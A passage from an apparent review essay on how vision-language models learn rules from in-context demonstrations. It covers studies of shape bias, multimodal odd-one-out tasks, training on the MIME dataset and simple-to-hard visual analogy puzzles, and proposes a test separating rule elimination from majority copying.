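### Which feature models choose when several fit

Accuracy is meaningless when the demonstrations support two rules equally, but researchers can still measure which rule a model prefers. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. Their task involved categories rather than analogies. The models learned made-up names for simple objects from either photographs or short descriptions such as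 "a red cube".

In one version, three red cubes share a name, and the model says whether the name also applies to a blue cube or a red sphere. In another, a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and the model has to name a yellow cube. A third version asks for the odd one out in a set where one object has an unusual colour and another an unusual shape. The researchers measured

shape bias = share of choices by shape − share of choices by colour

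The models generally preferred shape, as people do. This preference was stronger with photographs than with text in both naming tasks, but in the odd-one-out task Claude and GPT-4o mini preferred shape more strongly with text. Models also relied more on shape when a text description mentioned shape before colour than when it mentioned colour first. So the wording of a demonstration can favour one rule over another even when the facts stay the same.

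The same study tests the effect of varied examples almost directly. The researchers gave Gemini either one example of a category or three, and the three were identical in colour and shape, varied in colour, varied in shape, or varied in both. If varied examples eliminate rival rules, examples in several colours should lead the model to rely on shape. Gemini did accept more objects of the same shape when colour varied, with both photographs and text, and more objects of the same colour when only shape varied. But Allen and colleagues call the overall pattern noisy and inconsistent, and Gemini was surprisingly unlikely to extend the category name to new objects when both features varied.

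Similar examples can be informative. The experiment follows earlier work by the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, who found that people take three dalmatians to be examples of "dalmatian" but three dogs of different breeds to be examples of "dog". Suppose one dog in 50 is a dalmatian. If the category is "dog" and three examples are picked at random, the chance that all three are dalmatians is (1/50)³, or one in 125,000. If the category is "dalmatian", the chance is 100%. Three dalmatians are therefore strong evidence for the narrower category, provided that the examples are a random sample.

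This reasoning can mislead a solver when the designer overlooked a coincidence. In the grey-object puzzle, if the designer had placed the colours at random, red would appear on the left in all four demonstrations only one time in 16, so a sensible solver might conclude that red matters. Repetition can make a shortcut more convincing even when it doesn't rule out any other explanation.

### Finding the odd one out from text and images

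Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, used a task in which the demonstrations determine the rule. The items are odd-one-out puzzles, not analogies, and each comes as both an image and a sentence. Each item contains several objects, one with an unusual colour and one with an unusual shape. The demonstration answers are either all colours or all shapes, and the model must follow the same rule on the test item.

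Half the test items use colour and half use shape. A solver that sees everything correctly but always relies on the same feature would therefore score 50%. The table shows accuracy with no demonstrations and with four.

| Model | Text: none → four | Images: none → four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% → 88.4% | 45.2% → 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% → 80.5% | 43.6% → 76.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4% → 91.4% | 44.6% → 72.9% |
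| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% → 89.7% | 48.0% → 78.8% |

All four models did better with demonstrations, and three of them gained more from text than from images. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained slightly more from images but still scored higher with text. Two kinds of error were more common with images. A model that answers "star" when the demonstrations call for a colour has used the wrong feature, while one that answers with the wrong colour has the right feature but has misread or misjudged the picture.

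The answer given in a demonstration can be a shortcut to the rule. If that answer is "grey", it reveals that colour matters, even if the solver never looks at the picture. A model that still answers "star" has missed a clue in the text, so the difficulty can't lie only in reading the demonstration images.

The form of the answers also explains why extra demonstrations should add little, since one is enough to identify the rule. In a separate test with 290 images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 65.5% with one demonstration and 69.1% with four, or about three or four more correct answers per added demonstration. Wang and Li take the small gain as a sign that the model doesn't make full use of additional examples. The gain could equally be small because those examples contain no new information about the rule.

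Wang and Li also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. In the middle layers, the answers in the demonstrations drew mostly on the correct object in their images, even when the model got the test item wrong. The end of the test question drew on the demonstrations only in later layers, where the answers' focus on the correct object had weakened. They conclude that the models can work out the rule but often fail to apply it to the test item.

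To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened later layers' attention to the relevant parts of the demonstrations. Accuracy rose by at most about one point on the odd-one-out task and three others. This only weakly supports the idea that failure to transfer the rule is the main obstacle, although such a crude intervention might not reveal the obstacle even if it is real.

### Training on rules that nobody states

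If models neglect the images in demonstrations, training might correct this. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) first located the problem in Qwen3-VL-8B, using two arithmetic tasks from TrueMICL, a benchmark whose tasks require information from the demonstration images. In both tasks, the model has to work out which operation on the numbers in a picture gives the answer.

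The model got 99.8% right when it received the demonstrations as text, and also when it first wrote down what the images contained. When it answered directly from the images, it got 78.3% with a question that mentioned a mathematical result and 44.8% with a general instruction to look at the demonstrations and answer. Shabtay and colleagues infer that the model relied on hints in the question instead of learning the task from the images. Most of the drop came from a task in which the numbers appear on a clock face, where accuracy fell from 70.4% to 12.8%. On the other task, it fell from 86.1% to 76.7%.

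More demonstrations also helped on the other task. With the general instruction, accuracy rose from 62.0% with one demonstration to 91.3% with four. This is probably partly because extra demonstrations rule out wrong operations. If 2 and 2 give 4, the operation could be addition or multiplication, but if 3 and 1 also give 4, it must be addition. More examples also make the format of the task clearer.

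MIME is a training set built to teach models to use the images. Each of its 23,578 instances has one to five demonstrations, each an image with an answer, followed by a new image. All instances have the same general instruction, and no text states the rule. The last two columns below compare random guessing with Qwen3-8B, a language model that received only the text.

| Source | What the rule concerns | Instances | Guessing | Text only |
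|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons | Number of sides | 5,000 | 7.1% | 23.0% |
| Bongard-style shapes | A property such as size or fill | 5,000 | 50.0% | 27.5% |
| ARC-style grids | How one grid turns into another | 5,000 | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Triangles | Arithmetic with numbers at the corners | 5,000 | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| CLEVR scenes | Counting and arithmetic with objects | 3,578 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Shabtay and colleagues report that the text-only model was near chance on average, but two of the sources contain clues. The model scored three times the guessing rate on polygons and about two and a half times on triangles. Its low score on the Bongard-style shapes doesn't rule out clues there either. If all its answers on those shapes were valid, a solver that always chose the opposite would be right 72.5% of the time. A stricter check would be to train a model on MIME without the images and see how much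 it learned.

### What the training changed

The team trained three models on MIME and tested them on 11 other tasks with one, two or four demonstrations. With the general instruction, average accuracy rose from 62.3% to 77.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 57.2% to 65.3% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, and from 37.7% to 55.7% for Granite-Vision-4.1-4B. The team also tried Wang and Li's attention method on Qwen3-VL-8B, and the average stayed at 62.3%.

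Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 7.5 points higher when the question described the task. After training, the difference in average accuracy almost vanished (77.6% against 77.4%), but on the clock task the description still raised accuracy from 62.8% to 86.4%.

To check that the trained model used the demonstrations, the researchers scrambled or replaced them. These are the resulting accuracies on five TrueMICL tasks with four demonstrations, calculated from the published drops:

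| Demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-8B | After training on MIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.6% | 88.6% |
| Answers shuffled | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| Images shuffled | 36.1% | 36.6% |
| Taken from a different rule | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| None | 32.4% | 25.7% |

When the images and answers no longer matched, the trained model did no better than the untrained one, so its whole advantage depended on their pairing, not on the answers alone.

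Shuffling the demonstrations' outputs cannot show that the model found the intended relation. In the grey-object puzzle, shuffling would break both the colour rule and the position rule, so a model using either would fail. The check rules out simple copying, but not reliance on a coincidental link between the images and the answers.

In another comparison, Shabtay and colleagues trained the same model on the same instances but stated the rule in the prompt. With four demonstrations, the model reached 78.9%, compared with 88.6% when the rule was hidden. Training with the rule stated still produced 56% of the improvement from training with it hidden, and 71% with two demonstrations, although the team describes hiding the rule as necessary. Hiding the rule helps, and much of the remaining benefit may come from practice with the format.

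A variant of the training hid each demonstration's answer half the time, which forced the model to get information from the image alone. Average accuracy was about the same, but the model became less sensitive to prompt layout. When the researchers removed the instruction and put all the demonstrations in one message, the model trained the ordinary way lost 13.8 points on TrueMICL, while the one trained with hidden answers lost 5.4.

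The trained Qwen model also matched the much larger Claude Opus 5 on TrueMICL, scoring 76.2% to Claude's 76.1%. This result depends heavily on the clock task, where the trained model scored 62.8% and Claude 36.1%. On the other four tasks, Claude averaged 86.1% and the trained model 79.6%. Practice in arithmetic may explain part of the improvement, since leaving the triangle puzzles out of the training data lowered the score by 10.2 points, while leaving out any other source changed it by 2.6 points or less. The researchers checked that the test images looked different from the training images, but a model can use the same arithmetic on images that look different.

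### Little improvement on abstract puzzles

Most of the 11 test tasks connect a picture to a word or number rather than to another picture, so they are not visual analogies in the usual sense. The closest test is MARVEL, a set of abstract visual puzzles where random guessing scores 25%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.0% on it before training, 29.1% after training on MIME, and 31.6% after training on the variant with hidden answers.

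These gains are small and start from a score close to chance, even though MIME includes ARC-style grids and Bongard-style shapes. Leaving out the ARC-style grids lowered the TrueMICL score by only 2.4 points, so the grids contributed little there too. Shabtay and colleagues count MARVEL among the abilities that improved, but the result is better evidence that learning to read demonstrations isn't enough for abstract puzzles. The result is also only an accuracy score, so it doesn't show whether the trained models used fewer shortcuts.

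### From simple analogies to hard ones

*Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (Park, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a true visual analogy task. As with VARC and its 24 examples, the training changed the models' weights, but every puzzle also includes two demonstrations in the prompt. Each demonstration is a row of three panels that follows one of four relations. Under the relation OR, for example, the third panel contains every shape in either of the first two. The model completes a third row by choosing one of four panels.

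The distractors make the puzzle hard to solve without the demonstrations. Each distractor completes the last row according to a relation other than the one demonstrated, so a solver that looks only for a panel that makes sense in the last row has four reasonable choices.

In the simple puzzles, the relation applies to the same attribute in every row. If the demonstrations combine types of shape, so does the last row. In the hard puzzles, the attribute changes from row to row, so one demonstration might combine types of line and another sizes of shape, while the last row combines colours. The hard puzzles also use pairings of relation and attribute that never appear in the training images.

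A model trained only on simple puzzles could learn to find the attribute that changed in the demonstrations and continue that change in the last row. This shortcut always works on the simple puzzles, but on the hard ones it always leads the model to the wrong attribute. Park and colleagues did not test whether models use it, but one of their variants gives the idea some support. When they kept the attribute the same and changed only the pairings, training on simple puzzles did prepare the models for the harder ones. The change of attribute may therefore be the main obstacle.

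The table gives accuracy on hard puzzles shown as images. The last two columns are for models that also trained on hard puzzles in text form. The models in the last column first trained on turning pictures of simple puzzles into text.

| Model | Simple puzzles only | Plus hard puzzles as text | Plus initial practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B | At most 25% | 35% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0–1% | 27% | 42% |
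| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 17% | 34% |

The models had already seen the hard relations in text, so the improvement shows that they could transfer them to images, not that they could work out a new kind of analogy from its demonstrations. The two Qwen models scored even higher, 48% and 44%, when they were trained to always write out the picture as text before solving the puzzle, so reading the image was evidently part of the difficulty.

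The scoring was unusually strict. A model had to choose the right panel and also identify the relation and the attribute in both the demonstrations and the last row. A right panel reached by a lucky guess or a shortcut did not count if the stated rule was wrong, so scores could fall below the 25% expected from guessing. The combined score also does not show how often such shortcuts led to the right panel.

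### The missing test on analogies

None of the studies discussed here changed the number or variety of demonstrations in visual analogies and measured both accuracy and the rule the model used. Allen and colleagues varied the examples and measured which feature models preferred, but they tested category names rather than analogies. Wang and Li could tell from the answers whether a model used colour or shape, but they reported only accuracy when they changed the number of demonstrations. Park and colleagues graded the relation that models stated in true analogies, but they always used two demonstrations.

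The grey-object puzzle could serve as such a test, with both text and image inputs. Researchers could give a model two, four or six demonstrations, with the red object on the left in all of them or all but one. The test item would have the red object on the right, so turning the left object grey would indicate the position rule and turning the red object grey would indicate a colour shortcut.

A single demonstration with red on the right rules out the colour rule, however many others fit it, so including this exception would help distinguish models that eliminate rival rules from models that copy the majority. A model that eliminates rules should stop using colour, while one that copies the majority should still turn the red object grey when five of six demonstrations fit the colour rule. Moving the exception to the end of the prompt would show whether the model gives extra weight to the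 last example, as the models in the 2024 study did.
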